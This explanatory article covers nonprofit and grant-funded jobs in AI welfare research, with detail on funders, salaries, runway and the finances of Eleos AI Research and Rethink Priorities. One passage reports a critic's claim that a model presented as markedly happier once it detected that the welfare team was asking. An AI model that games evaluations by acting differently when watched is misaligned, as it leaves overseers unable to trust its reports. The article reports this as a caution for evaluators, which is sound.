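# Nonprofit and grant-funded research jobs in AI welfare

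## What AI welfare researchers at nonprofits do and who pays them

AI welfare researchers study whether AI systems have, or could have, wellbeing, and what people should do if they might. Their work depends on the idea of moral status, which means mattering morally for one's own sake. Most people think a dog has it and a chair does not. Funders usually call the field "digital minds", a term for AI systems that have, or seem to have, mental features such as consciousness, preferences or feelings. Nobody has shown that any existing system has moral status, and experts disagree about whether a computer program ever could. In *Understanding the moral status of digital minds*, the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours counts the question among the world's top emerging challenges but says the field is not very developed.

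Some AI welfare researchers work for AI companies, and others hold university posts. *The State of AI Consciousness Research* notes that Anthropic and Google DeepMind both employ researchers on AI consciousness. The rest work at small nonprofits or live on philanthropic grants, so their pay comes from donations, and someone has to raise more when the money runs out.

### The work itself

The technical work resembles other machine-learning research. In its 2026 *Research Scientist* posting, Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, asks for people who can design experiments on large language models (the systems behind chatbots), revise them quickly, and build the software to run them. The experiments concern what models prefer, whether they can introspect, and how they represent valence, the pleasantness or unpleasantness of a state. Staff also write papers and blog posts, give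 talks, and work with outside researchers. They come to the office at least three days a week.

Some of this goes into welfare evaluations, which examine a model for signs of distress, settled preferences and the like. Eleos evaluated Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 in 2025 and Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, the second before its release. A model's answers about itself are weak evidence. *Functional Emotions and the Pope's Encyclical on AI*, the mid-2026 issue of the quarterly Digital Minds Newsletter, relays an objection from the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz to Anthropic's own assessments. Probes of one model's internal activity showed it presenting as markedly happier once it detected that the welfare team was asking, which Mowshowitz took as a sign that models learn to do well on these tests. Evaluators therefore need evidence beyond interviews, such as which options a model chooses.

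Rethink Priorities, a research institute that also studies animal welfare, has tried to combine many kinds of evidence about AI consciousness in one model, the Digital Consciousness Model. It weighs over 200 indicators under 13 perspectives on what consciousness is, according to *Assessing AI Consciousness* (Rethink Priorities, 2026). Current language models scored well above a 1960s chatbot and far below humans, according to *The Vatican, AI Legal Personhood, and Claude’s Constitution* (Caviola, Millership and Saad, 2026). This work is mostly reading, scoring and statistics, and its results can't be more reliable than the theories it draws on.

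Other researchers study people. At Sentience Institute, they write survey questions about AI and moral concern, recruit members of the public to respond and analyze the answers. Its researchers Janet Pauketat, Ali Ladak and Jacy Reese Anthis reported in early 2026 that data from Prolific, a commercial online panel, may significantly understate the public's moral concern for AI compared with nationally representative samples. Caviola, Saad and Millership (2026), in *Digital Minds in 2025*, report a forecasting survey in which most experts gave at least a 50% probability to conscious AI arriving by 2050. Surveys of experts have a sampling problem too, because experts may have entered their field already thinking the subject worth their time, as Birnbaum (2026) cautions in *Laying Some Cause-Prioritization Groundwork for Digital Minds*.

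Philosophers in these jobs write papers and long reports. Writing for Rethink Priorities, Christian de Weerd argued that biological naturalism, roughly the view that consciousness depends on living biology, remains underdeveloped as a research program. Patrick Butlin of Eleos has written on whether AI systems have desires. Derek Shiller of Rethink Priorities projected that hundreds of millions of digital minds could exist by the early 2030s.

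Advice to AI developers is harder to observe from outside. Eleos published its thinking on whether Claude should be able to leave a conversation, and in 2025 Anthropic gave the model a way to end distressing ones, but the sequence alone does not establish whether either organization influenced the other. MATS's *Rosie Campbell (Eleos)*, a page describing a placement with Eleos's managing director through the MATS training program, makes the stronger claim that a working group at Constellation helped shape many of the early welfare measures at companies such as Anthropic. Eleos hopes to relaunch that group, so it has some interest in the group being seen as effective.

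Much of the work is not research. The same placement also covers running events, such as a workshop for lawyers on AI welfare, and helping with communications, internal systems and relations with AI companies. Eleos AI Research's *Head of Operations* posting covers tracking the budget, meeting grant deadlines, reporting to funders and overseeing an outside firm that handles much of the daily administration. At an organization without such a person, a researcher or director has to take time from other work to do these tasks.

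### Four ways to hold the work

An employee has a contract with the organization, which pays a salary, withholds taxes and often provides health insurance and a pension. When a grant ends, the organization can draw on savings, move the employee to another project or look for a new funder. If none of that works, the employee loses the job. In the United States, a laid-off worker can usually claim unemployment benefits, though many states do not require the smallest nonprofits to take part in the program.

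A contractor sells services to the organization for a fee, usually for a set period or task. Contractors bear most of the risk. They arrange their own insurance, taxes and holidays, and an organization short of money can let their contract lapse, perhaps with little warning.

A fellow paid through a host institution is on that institution's payroll, but a funder covers the cost. The University of Toronto's *Artificial Consciousness Initiative*, a three-year pilot that Longview Philanthropy supports, includes a postdoctoral fellowship of this kind. If the funder withdrew early, the host and the fellow would have to rely on the terms of their contracts. When the fellowship ends as planned, the host normally owes nothing further, and the fellow may have no next post.

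An individual paid directly by a funder has a grant agreement and no employer. The money may come as a stipend, a fixed sum for living and working costs, usually without employee benefits. The researcher alone bears the risk of having no income after the grant ends, as well as the cost of illness or a project that overruns. While the grant lasts, though, someone who has received the full sum in advance can be more financially secure than an employee whose organization has three months of money left. Prizes are riskier still for the researcher, who does the work first and may get nothing. Cambridge Digital Minds' *Inter-AI Morality Prize*, for research on how AI systems treat one another, offers a first prize of $20,000.

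The title "fellow" can refer to very different arrangements. The Digital Minds Fellowship at Cambridge in August 2026 was a week-long residential program. PRISM, a nonprofit that helps to run it, also supports a six-month, part-time scholarship with the education group Neuromatch. Longview Philanthropy's Research Fellowships on Digital Sentience offered one to two years' salary, which made them effectively jobs.

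### From a donation to a salary

The money usually comes from a wealthy donor or a foundation. Few donors have time to judge proposals on machine consciousness, so many rely on a grantmaker, an organization that finds and assesses projects, or give to a fund that the grantmaker distributes. In May 2025, Longview's program officer Zach Freitas-Groff announced a call for proposals from Longview, Macroscopic Ventures and The Navigation Fund, which named their arrangement the Digital Sentience Consortium (posting as zdgroff, 2025, *Digital sentience funding opportunities*).

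A nonprofit that wants to hire applies to a grantmaker with a plan and a budget. The budget covers the new post's salary, payroll taxes and insurance, and perhaps a share of rent and administration. If the grantmaker agrees, the two sign a grant agreement and the nonprofit advertises the post. The nonprofit later reports on what it did with the money. The job lasts until the grant money runs out, unless the nonprofit is willing and able to fund it from elsewhere.

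Whether it can do so depends on the terms of its other income. Donors give restricted funding for a named project or team, and the organization cannot move that money to other uses. It can spend unrestricted funding on whatever it judges best. A nonprofit can therefore have plenty of money in the bank and still lay off a researcher, because the money is restricted to other projects.

The usual measure of safety is runway, the number of months an organization or person could keep spending at the present rate with no new income:

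runway in months = (assets ÷ yearly spending) × 12

A nonprofit that holds $900,000 and spends $1.2 million a year has a runway of nine months. But if $400,000 of that money is restricted to a survey project that costs $200,000 a year, the survey team has 24 months. Everyone else has six months, because the remaining $500,000 must cover $1 million of yearly spending. An applicant who hears only the nine-month figure would be wrong about how long any job there is funded. The formula also assumes level spending, so hiring shortens the runway immediately. It works only if "assets" means money the organization can spend, not furniture or pledges that haven't arrived.

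Organizations seeking donations often state their room for more funding, the extra money they say they could use well in a given period. This is their own estimate, and donors may not give that much. Grantmakers publish similar figures. According to a Longview notice reproduced on the listing site Granted AI, vetted proposals totaling about $2.5 million from the consortium's call went unfunded.

Projects with no legal body to receive a grant can use a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that receives grants and employs staff on a project's behalf, commonly for a percentage of the project's income. But a sponsor normally spends on a project only what that project has raised, so a large sponsor's reserves protect the staff less than they might expect. Longview Philanthropy's 2025 *Request for Proposals* also offered founders of new organizations the possibility of free operational support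 alongside a grant.

### The field and its funders in 2026

The field is tiny. In January 2026, Birnbaum estimated that it likely had fewer than 50 full-time workers and funding probably in the low millions of dollars, compared with a few thousand researchers and a few hundred million dollars for AI safety. These are one observer's rough figures, from a post with a stated confidence of "medium", but they fit other signs of the field's size. About 150 people came to Eleos's conference in late 2025, and if the headcount is right, most of them presumably had another main job. If the funding estimate is also about right, the proposals left unfunded after the 2025 call sought an amount comparable to the field's whole budget.

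Funding has probably grown since then. Longview Philanthropy's 2026 *Request for Proposals* invited applications for project grants, research fellowships and career development fellowships until July 24. According to Media Rights Agenda's *Longview Philanthropy Opens Applications for Digital Minds Research, AI Ethics Grants*, typical project grants would range from $50,000 to $2 million, and both organizations and independent researchers could apply. A $2 million grant could pay for several jobs.

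The main nonprofits, going by the Digital Minds Newsletter and the two issues before it, are these:

- Eleos AI Research evaluates models, advises developers and holds a yearly conference, and it pays high salaries for so young an organization.
- Rethink Priorities houses the AI Cognition Initiative, a research team inside a larger institute.
- Sentience Institute studies public attitudes toward AI on a very small budget.
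- Reciprocal Research, which Cameron Berg founded in early 2026, runs experiments on AI consciousness with methods from interpretability (the study of models' internal workings) and neuroscience.
- PRISM, the Partnership for Research Into Sentient Machines, launched in 2025 with seed money from the company Conscium and concentrates on courses, workshops and a podcast.
- Sentient Futures, formerly AI for Animals, organizes conferences and an incubator whose first round had more than 120 mentors and mentees.
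- Future Impact Group supports research projects on AI sentience with mentors from other organizations.

University groups work closely with the nonprofits. New York University's Center for Mind, Ethics, and Policy hires its own researchers, and Cambridge Digital Minds runs its programs with PRISM's operational support. The newsletter is a well-informed guide to who is active in the field, but it isn't independent of it, since PRISM lists it among its projects and one of its editors, Lucius Caviola, directs Cambridge Digital Minds. Caviola and Austin Smith interviewed experts for *Digital Minds Governance*, which describes the field as philosophically narrow because it relies heavily on Western analytic philosophy and on computational functionalism, the view that the right kind of computation is enough for a mind.

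The list of funders is shorter:

- Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors and makes grants, has run the field's two main open calls.
- Macroscopic Ventures names AI welfare as a focus area and expected, as of January 2026, to expand its grantmaking significantly.
- The Navigation Fund took part in the 2025 call and has since transferred this work to the Astera Institute.
- The Astera Institute also plans to put more than $600 million over a decade into neuroscience, including how the brain produces conscious experience, a sum far beyond anything in AI welfare.
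- Good Ventures, a foundation, appeared in January 2026 to be open to digital-minds grants that Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) recommends.
- Foresight Institute accepts applications all year in neighboring areas such as whole brain emulation, the attempt to copy a brain in software.

Funder concentration, the degree to which an organization's or a field's income comes from a few sources, is clearly high here. Three of the six funders ran the 2025 call together, which saved applicants some paperwork but left rejected applicants with fewer other funders to try.

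## Eleos AI Research: high salaries at a young organization

Few funders pay for AI welfare research, but salaries can be high. In 2026 Eleos AI Research, which had a staff of about four, advertised a research post at up to $428,982 a year. Its total income in 2024, its first year, was $762,250. Anyone considering the job had to trust that Eleos had since received much more money and that the funding would last.

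### From a company's request to a staff of four

Eleos began with a request from Anthropic, according to Robert Long, who spoke to 80,000 Hours in November 2025. Long is a philosopher who had moved to San Francisco for a fellowship at the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. Two years before the interview, Anthropic asked him and Jeff Sebo of New York University to study what the company should think and do about AI welfare. Kyle Fish, whose formal background was in making a vaccine, was among the people who told Long to scale the work up. Fish became a co-founder and did much of the setting up, then left to start Anthropic's own welfare program. Kathleen Finlinson, who had worked in AI forecasting and lived in a Zen monastery for a long time, helped Long finish the launch. The account is a friendly one, and the interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, told listeners at the start that she is a close friend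 of Long's and sits on Eleos's board.

The US tax authority recognized Eleos as a charity in July 2024, according to Holdings' online profile *Eleos Ai Research Inc*. Policy text in Eleos's first tax return, republished by Siviq, refers to a "Frontier Ethics Research Institute", so the founders may have had another name in mind.

The staff grew slowly at first. Rodriguez's summary of the interview gives a staff of three in late 2025, but Long named three colleagues besides himself, and the job site that carried the 2026 operations posting lists four employees. Rosie Campbell, the managing director, is a former research engineer who worked on policy for dangerous-capability evaluations at OpenAI, according to her MATS profile. Patrick Butlin, the senior research lead, came from two philosophy-heavy institutes in Oxford. Larissa Schiavo works on communications and events. Butlin had co-written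 a 2023 paper with Long about indicators of consciousness, and Campbell had written about AI welfare and discussed it with Long before joining. Early hiring seems to have relied partly on personal acquaintance, as one would expect in a field of a few dozen people.

### Reports, evaluations and meetings

Long and Sebo led the report that grew out of Anthropic's request. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) argues that some AI systems in the near future might realistically be conscious or robustly agentic, meaning roughly that they pursue their own goals in a sophisticated way, and that either property could give them moral status. It does not claim that any AI system is conscious. Because nobody can settle the matter yet, people could harm systems that matter or care for systems that don't. The report therefore recommends that companies and policymakers improve their understanding before they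 have to make large decisions. To resist this argument, a skeptic has to show that the possibility is remote, because the report already grants that it is unproven.

Long told 80,000 Hours that he wanted the report to make people at AI companies and in government feel allowed to work on the subject, and that it wasn't primarily philosophical. In late 2025 he and his colleagues were writing a sequel about welfare evaluations, covering the existing kinds, their results so far and how they should develop.

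The evaluations are the most unusual part of the job. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, Eleos staff talked with it at length about its preferences and how it felt about deployment, and ran some experiments on those preferences. Claude tended to describe loneliness between conversations and distress at losing its memories. Long didn't dismiss these statements, but he doubted them because a model has no evident way to notice the gap between conversations. He suggested that Claude might have absorbed the idea from its training data and be sincerely upset, or that it might be predicting how an AI would feel. Much of an evaluator's work is thinking of such rival explanations and finding experiments that could distinguish them.

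The published result can be short. In the system card for Claude Opus 4, which reports Anthropic's tests of the model, the section on the external welfare evaluation starts on page 55 and ends by page 56. NYU (2025), announcing a public discussion of the results, noted that Anthropic and Eleos had warned against taking the evidence at face value. A researcher who needs publications for an academic career may want to ask Eleos how much of this work its staff can publish separately.

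Eleos again relied mainly on interviews when it assessed Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. According to an online digest of the model's system card, on a page titled *Eleos AI Research*, the model was significantly less suggestible on welfare topics than Opus 4. It readily spoke as though it had experiences but routinely hedged those remarks. Lower suggestibility is useful to an evaluator because the answers depend less on the wording of the question. The answers may still be false, since a company can train a model to give the same answer every time, regardless of what is or isn't going on inside it.

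Eleos spends much of its remaining effort on meetings. It ran a workshop in January 2025 and its first large conference late that year, at Lighthaven in Berkeley. One attendee complained in *Takeaways from the Eleos conference on AI consciousness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that philosophers hedge too much and avoid describing language models in terms of beliefs and desires even where doing so is clearly useful. Long would probably accept part of this description. He wants Eleos to be the buttoned-down part of the field, and he worries that the public will come to associate AI welfare with wild speculation or psychedelics. People who prefer bold claims might not enjoy working there.

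Eleos also keeps its scope narrow. Long divides the field into four questions: what would make an AI system matter, how anyone would know, what people should do, and where it is all heading. Eleos works on the middle two and leaves most fundamental philosophy and long-range strategy to others. In Eleos AI's *Research priorities for AI welfare*, the organization lists five priorities:

- concrete measures that would improve the welfare of AI systems
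- frameworks for cooperation between humans and AI
- the use of AI progress to speed up welfare research
- standardized welfare evaluations
- credible communication about the subject

Eleos has not always described its work consistently. It reported active engagement with leading AI companies and policymakers in its tax return for 2024. A year later, Long said in an interview that it hadn't really worked on law and policy at all, and that its practical advice was aimed at AI companies for now. The interview is probably the better guide to what a new researcher would do.

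### The 2026 openings

Eleos advertised jobs for research scientists and a head of operations in 2026. The salary for each depends on seniority.

| | Research scientist | Head of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly salary | $201,634 to $428,982 | $183,696 to $277,000 |
| Days in the Berkeley office | At least 3 a week | Up to 5 a week |
| Main requirement | A record of leading and publishing influential experimental machine-learning research | Several years in operations, finance, compliance or similar work |
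| Helpful extras | A PhD in computer science or the cognitive sciences; experience in mechanistic interpretability | Knowledge of nonprofit finance and regulation; experience with grants |

The benefits are the same for both. Eleos pays all of employees' health, dental and vision premiums and 75% of their dependents'. It matches employees' contributions to a 401(k), the usual American workplace pension, up to 6% of salary. The match vests immediately, so employees keep all of it even if they leave after a few months. Eleos also offers unlimited paid time off, parental leave and help with moving to the San Francisco Bay Area. It may sponsor a visa, depending on the applicant's situation.

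These salaries make sense given what the same people could earn elsewhere. OpenAI has advertised $250,000 to $445,000 plus equity for research scientists. Eleos offers nearly the same base salary at the top of the range, and the gap at the bottom is about $48,000. Eleos has no shares to give, and equity at a successful AI company can be worth more than the salary. Even so, a machine-learning researcher would give up much less by joining Eleos than people usually expect of a move to a small charity. Long said in late 2025 that Eleos was probably limited more by talent than by money, which may explain the high salaries.

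The requirements in Eleos AI Research's scientist posting favor established machine-learning researchers. Eleos requires a record of leading and publishing experiments, but treats a PhD and familiarity with existing work on AI welfare or safety as extras. Someone new to AI welfare can apply if they have a strong interest in it, but they need experience in machine learning. Eleos describes the work as lying between machine learning, cognitive science and philosophy of mind, but doesn't list philosophy among its preferred PhD fields. Long and Butlin already cover the philosophy. A philosopher with no experimental papers would have little chance at this job, however good their work on consciousness.

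That contrasts with Long's invitation to listeners a few months earlier to join the field as a whole. He said that useful people could come from anywhere and didn't need formal training in philosophy, neuroscience or AI. He said some evaluations require real technical skill, but a newcomer could learn to run the simpler ones, which only test how a model responds to a given input. Most of these newcomers would have to start without a salary from Eleos. Eleos has so few staff that it has little time for training, and Long said he was heartbroken by how many talented people he had no time to supervise.

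Temporary placements through the MATS program are another way into Eleos. Campbell's placement is for generalists, while MATS's *Patrick Butlin* describes a more academic one, with one to two hours of individual supervision a week. Its fellows can work on questions such as what introspection is and why it matters for AI welfare, or what psychiatry could teach people who want to build healthy AI minds. It would suit a philosopher. A placement isn't a job, but it lets Eleos and the fellow try working together, and Eleos has hired people it already knew.

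The operations job is open to more people, since it requires no research record and treats knowledge of AI welfare as a bonus. According to the Eleos AI Research posting, the person hired tracks how long the organization's money will last, so they will know sooner than most colleagues if it is running low.

### Pay against income

Eleos's 2024 return reports revenue of $762,250, all but $250 of it from contributions. One research scientist would cost about 26% of that revenue at the bottom of the salary range and about 56% at the top. The head of operations would cost between 24% and 36%. Several websites reproduce figures from the return, usually rounded. Impala's *Eleos AI Research Inc*, a profile that ChatGPT wrote, gives revenue of $762,200.

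Hiring one person for each job at the lowest advertised salary would cost $385,330 a year before payroll taxes, insurance and pension contributions. That is about $85,000 more than Eleos's total spending in 2024. The full pension match for one scientist at the bottom of the salary range would be about $12,100, more than the $8,745 Eleos reported for "other employee benefits" in all of 2024.

The comparison shows that the jobs depend on money Eleos raised after 2024. It doesn't show that Eleos can't afford them, because a new charity's first return is a poor guide to its finances two years later.

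Eleos's savings from its first year could not have paid these salaries. It spent $299,995 in 2024 and ended the year with net assets of $462,255, nearly all of it cash. At that rate of spending, it had a runway of about 18 months. But Eleos was new and may have spent most of that money in the second half of the year, in which case its yearly rate was nearer $600,000 and its runway about nine months. In 2025 it took on a bigger program, including the conference. That November, Long told listeners, "very loudly" as he put it, that Eleos was fundraising and needed money. By June 2026 it was advertising for scientists at salaries close to OpenAI's. Either Eleos received substantial new money in 2025 or early 2026, or it had firm enough promises to start hiring.

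The amount must be large by the field's standards. For illustration, if six people each earned $200,000, their salaries alone would come to $1.2 million a year, more than one and a half times the 2024 income. Eleos doesn't list its existing staff's salaries in the return. It reported $224,897 in wages but no pay for its three listed officers and directors, Fish, Long and Rodriguez.

Neither the job postings nor the 2024 return identifies who funded the 2026 hiring or how long the funding will last. Longview Philanthropy is the clearest lead. Its notice about its digital-minds fund, reproduced by Granted AI, named Eleos as an example of the nonprofits it aimed to support for work with AI companies, but gave no amount or period for that support. Individuals also donate. *Eleos AI Research Inc*, a public donation page, carries messages from people who believe AI systems might be able to suffer,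 but small gifts of this kind would rarely cover a $200,000 salary.

It is equally unclear how much Eleos depends on its largest donor. According to Impala's profile, no single funder provides half of the revenue. Simplify, a job site, warns in its profile *Eleos AI Research* that Eleos would suffer immediately if major philanthropists withdrew. Neither profile offers evidence. The public copy of the return omits donors' names and the size of their gifts, as is normal for an American charity, so it can't settle the question.

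### Testing a company's models with its permission

Simplify also describes Eleos as taking philanthropic money but no corporate donations. The 2024 return partly supports this, because Eleos reported no income from services that year and so declared no consulting or evaluation fees from AI companies. But the donors are anonymous, so a company could still have made a gift. The return also doesn't cover the two Claude evaluations, which came in 2025 and 2026. Long called the first "officially commissioned", which leaves open whether Anthropic paid for it.

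Simplify cites no written policy for its claim. Depending on its wording, a ban on corporate donations might still allow fees, free computing time, free use of a model, or gifts from people who became rich at AI companies. An applicant who cares about independence may want to ask Eleos which of these it accepts.

Even a strict policy would not solve the larger problem that only Anthropic can let outsiders test a Claude model before release. If Eleos published something embarrassing, Anthropic could decline to invite it back, and Eleos would lose work that helps distinguish it from a university department. Even without pressure from Anthropic, researchers who hope for another invitation may choose milder words without quite noticing. Eleos and Anthropic also have close personal ties. At the NYU discussion in July 2025, Fish presented Anthropic's internal evaluation alongside Long, with whom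 he had founded Eleos the year before.

The bias could also run the other way. Donors support Eleos because they think AI systems might matter morally, and repeated findings that there was nothing to worry about would weaken the case for giving. Eleos therefore has reasons both to play down and to play up what it finds, and these may not cancel out.

Eleos's answer addresses some of these concerns better than others. Long defends working closely with companies on practical grounds. Society may not have long to sort out the philosophy and neuroscience before AI changes a great deal, so Eleos picks the research most likely to affect what people do. For now that means advising the companies, a focus he called extremely incomplete. He described the first Claude evaluation as both promising and insufficient. He has also said that people are especially bad at caring about unfamiliar minds when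 they can make money by not caring, which reflects poorly on the companies he advises.

Eleos has told the public not to read its evaluations as a clean bill of health, and that candor is some protection, but it doesn't solve the problem of access. The standardized evaluations on Eleos's list of priorities could help more, because anyone can run a public test on a released model without an invitation. Long gave an example from outside Eleos. After Anthropic reported that two copies of Claude left to talk to each other often drifted into rapturous mystical dialogue, someone ran the same test on many other models and turned it into a benchmark. But outsiders can't study a model before its release, and they usually can't inspect the inner workings of a commercial one. The scientists Eleos wants to hire would be well placed to do that kind of work, so its new research program may leave it needing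 more from the companies than interviews did.

### What an applicant can find out

Eleos's public return gives the main facts about its finances at the end of 2024. It shows almost no debt, and its totals agree with one another, but it has some defects. Eleos entered zero employees on a form that also reports wages and payroll taxes, and one schedule counts the same $762,000 of contributions twice. Eleos also reported no independent audit. These look like the mistakes of a new organization with nobody in charge of its paperwork, which is a good reason to hire a head of operations.

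More importantly, outsiders can't tell how much of the $462,255 was available for general salaries. Eleos indicated on the return that it doesn't follow the accounting standard under which nonprofits report restricted and unrestricted net assets separately, and it gave a single total. It's also unclear how much of the money Eleos has raised since is available for that purpose.

Financial figures also become public late. Long signed the 2024 return in November 2025, more than ten months after the year ended. If Eleos kept to that timetable, the latest accounts available to people who applied in June 2026 were 18 months old and predated most of the current staff's projects.

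Eleos AI Research's postings for the scientists and the operations role describe benefits in detail but give no contract length. In California, a job without a stated term is normally "at will", meaning the employer can end it at any time without giving a reason. Neither posting mentions severance pay or a notice period. A layoff would be harder on someone with a sponsored visa than on a citizen, since they may have only a couple of months to find another sponsor.

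According to its 2024 return, Eleos lets the public inspect its financial statements and tax forms, except donor lists, free of charge. Someone with an offer could request the latest statements and then ask Eleos about three things they won't contain: how many months of the salary it has secured, whether that money is restricted to the post, and what would happen to the post if the largest donor did not renew.

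## Rethink Priorities: a research team inside a larger institute

Rethink Priorities pays AI welfare researchers much less than Eleos does, but it employs far more people. Peter Wildeford and Marcus Davis founded it in 2018, and it also works on global health and on farmed and wild animals. It had 61 permanent staff at the end of 2024, according to a funding appeal (Rethink Priorities, 2024). Its size may make jobs there safer, because it can move people between projects and has more than one source of income. But in late 2025, according to the institute's own figures, the department that studies AI welfare had enough money for about six and a half months, less than any other department.

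### The department and its AI team

The AI welfare researchers work in a department called Worldview Investigations. Its philosophers and quantitative researchers compare very different ways of doing good, such as treating malaria, improving the lives of farmed shrimp and reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe. Digital minds matter to that comparison because there could be so many of them. Derek Shiller's *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) estimates their future number in two ways, by forecasting how widely people will adopt them for each use and by projecting the supply and efficiency of AI chips.

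In 2025 the institute launched the AI Cognition Initiative, as Caviola and colleagues recorded in their review of that year. The initiative is a research program within the department and has its own website. It studies the probability of AI consciousness, the mechanisms behind introspection, preferences and personality in language models, and AI systems' attitudes to risk. For the work on mechanisms, its staff have supervised early-career researchers from the Future Impact Group's fellowship.

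In its work on risk, the team studies how cautious an AI agent should be when it acts for someone, and how developers could measure and adjust that caution. This is closer to AI safety than to AI welfare, so someone who joins to study welfare may spend part of their time on safety. It also helps the team seek AI safety funding, which is a much larger pool. OpenAI paid for three papers on risk, according to Rethink Priorities' *Synthetic Cognitive Systems Initiative*, an earlier version of the team's website. That grant diversified the team's income, though it came from a company whose products the team studies.

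### Building the Digital Consciousness Model

The team is best known for the Digital Consciousness Model, which weighs the evidence that a system has experiences. In *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026) applied it to 2024 language models, humans, chickens and the 1960s chatbot ELIZA.

The model's 206 indicators are fairly specific properties, such as being made of carbon compounds, holding a representation of oneself, or solving unfamiliar visual puzzles. The researchers asked experts how likely each system was to have each property, and filled in the obvious answers themselves. The indicators serve as evidence for 20 broader features, such as intelligence, self-modeling and similarity to living things. Under each of the 13 perspectives, or "stances", some features are important and others are irrelevant. For example, neurons have great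 weight under a stance that ties consciousness to biology, but little under one based on person-like behavior.

For each stance, the model starts from a prior, the probability of consciousness before considering the evidence, and raises or lowers it according to the indicators. The researchers then average the 13 results, weighting each stance by how plausible experts find it. The weights come from a pilot survey for which the researchers approached about 30 specialists in philosophy of mind and cognitive science.

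The evidence counted against consciousness in the 2024 language models, though not decisively, and under some stances it counted in favor. The model's results strongly supported consciousness in chickens. Comparisons between systems are more useful than any single percentage, because the percentage depends partly on the prior. Shiller and colleagues urge particular caution about the probabilities. Answers to some indicator questions also depend on philosophy. For example, an expert asked whether a chatbot prefers certain activities must first decide what counts as a real preference.

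The project gives a fair idea of what the job involves. Researchers had to turn 13 loose bodies of theory into lists of features, write questions that experts could answer, run the surveys, program the model and explain the results to people who distrust the exercise. Four of the six authors worked at Rethink Priorities, one at the University of Barcelona and one at the Co-Sentience Initiative. The work needs repeating because companies keep releasing new AI models. *The Economist* used an updated version of the project's model for an article in August 2026.

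Few people funded this work. The institute's early research on digital consciousness began with unrestricted funding, according to Rethink Priorities' *2025 Results, 2026 Plans and Funding Needs* (2025). A single donor interested in digital minds then paid to create the model, according to the institute's 2024 appeal. If that donor had preferred another subject, the institute might have built the model years later or not at all.

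### Six and a half months

Rethink Priorities publishes more about its finances than most small nonprofits do. In his annual report, chief executive Davis (2025) listed the restricted money each department held on September 30, 2025 and the amount it expected to spend that year. Together, the two figures give each department's runway.

| Department | Restricted money held | Estimated 2025 spending | Runway in months |
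|---|---|---|---|
| Global Health and Development | $1,265,000 | $1,035,000 | 14.7 |
| Animal Welfare | $1,405,000 | $1,595,000 | 10.6 |
| Core Operations | $1,590,000 | $1,915,000 | 10.0 |
| Surveys and Data Analysis | $220,000 | $355,000 | 7.4 |
| AI Strategy (new) | $15,000 | $25,000 | 7.2 |
| Worldview Investigations | $445,000 | $825,000 | 6.5 |
| All of these together | $4,940,000 | $5,750,000 | 10.3 |

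The institute aims for at least 12 months of funding in every area, partly because its funders usually make decisions once a year. Only Global Health and Development met the target. Worldview Investigations would have needed another $380,000 to reach it. With no new income and the same spending, its restricted money would have run out in mid-April 2026.

That date is not a forecast of when the department would close, because the table excludes the many pending funding requests Davis mentioned. The institute also tries to keep a separate reserve of unrestricted money, enough to run the whole organization for about three months. With a proportional share of that reserve, Worldview Investigations would have had about nine and a half months of funding, still short of the target. The institute could give a struggling department more than its share. Three months of its $7.5 million core budget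 for 2026 would be nearly $1.9 million, enough to run Worldview Investigations for more than two years. But spending the whole reserve on one team would be reckless, and the amount the institute actually had may have differed from its three-month goal.

The figures may also make the AI team look more financially secure than it was. They cover the whole department, and donors may have given some of the $445,000 for other projects, such as comparing the welfare of different animal species. The published table doesn't list the AI researchers' runway separately, so it could have been longer or shorter than 6.5 months.

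Davis estimated the department's room for more funding at $2 million through the end of 2026, almost two and a half times its yearly spending. As examples of how it would use the money, he listed $825,000 for comparing causes and $130,000 for studying the policy and social implications of digital consciousness. The department could therefore grow a great deal without adding many AI welfare posts. The surveys department sought between $50,000 and $200,000 for research on how to understand and communicate about digital minds, so some AI welfare jobs could appear there instead.

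### Money that cannot move

At the end of September 2025, Global Health and Development held $230,000 more than it expected to spend in a year. That sum would have funded Worldview Investigations for about three more months, but if donors gave it for global health, the institute cannot use it to pay a philosopher who studies AI. An applicant to Worldview Investigations who divided the institute's total restricted money by its total spending would get a runway of 10.3 months, nearly four months longer than the department's own.

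Unrestricted money lets a large employer protect a small team, but Rethink Priorities has little of it. Davis reported that most of its funding is tied to particular projects or causes, and that its main institutional funders typically don't give unrestricted money.

Some grants fall between unrestricted funding and funding for a single project. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, recommended $2.1 million for the institute in January 2024, according to Longterm Wiki's *Grant*, an online record of the award. The grant was for general support, but its description named six programs, including Worldview Investigations. These terms may let managers move money among the named programs, though not necessarily spend it on anything else. That flexibility protects a researcher better than a grant for one project does.

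The institute probably has many more donors than Eleos, but most of its money came through a few grantmakers. Grantable's *Rethink Priorities*, a funding profile compiled from tax filings, lists 22 grantmakers that gave a total of $42.5 million between 2020 and 2024. Silicon Valley Community Foundation gave almost half of that, and together with Good Ventures and National Philanthropic Trust it gave 78%. These percentages are hard to interpret because Silicon Valley Community Foundation and National Philanthropic Trust mainly pass on money for donors who hold accounts with them. The $21 million from Silicon Valley Community Foundation could have come from one donor or dozens. In its year-end summary, Rethink Priorities (2023) named Open Philanthropy as its largest funder.

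Worldview Investigations has depended on flexible money more than other departments have. In a fundraising appeal that November, Rethink Priorities (2023) said that unrestricted funds and individual donors had paid for its work on comparing causes, and warned that much of this work might not happen without more support. Large foundations often wait until an idea is well developed, and research on AI consciousness was still at an early stage. The department's researchers therefore compete with the rest of the institute for flexible money, which is its scarcest kind of funding.

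Davis's 2025 report gives some idea of where they stand in that competition. He described how the institute would probably spend unrestricted gifts of three sizes. It would spend $250,000 on finance, human resources, technology and evaluation. With $1 million it could pay for exploratory projects, one of several examples being studies of digital minds. He listed the expansion of AI cognition and digital consciousness research, alongside other work, only at $2.5 million. An institute has good reasons to fund its operations first, but a researcher on an experimental project should know about these priorities.

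Donors can also give directly to the team through Rethink Priorities' donation page, *AI Cognition Initiative*, which sends people elsewhere if they want to make unrestricted gifts. Money given to the team can't be spent on the institute's other work, such as shrimp welfare or malaria. But a gift can raise the team's budget by less than its full amount if managers respond by moving unrestricted money to other departments. The institute acknowledged in 2024 that this could happen in areas other than animal welfare and AI, and offered to raise a department's budget by the full amount of a gift if the donor was worried.

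### What does protect staff

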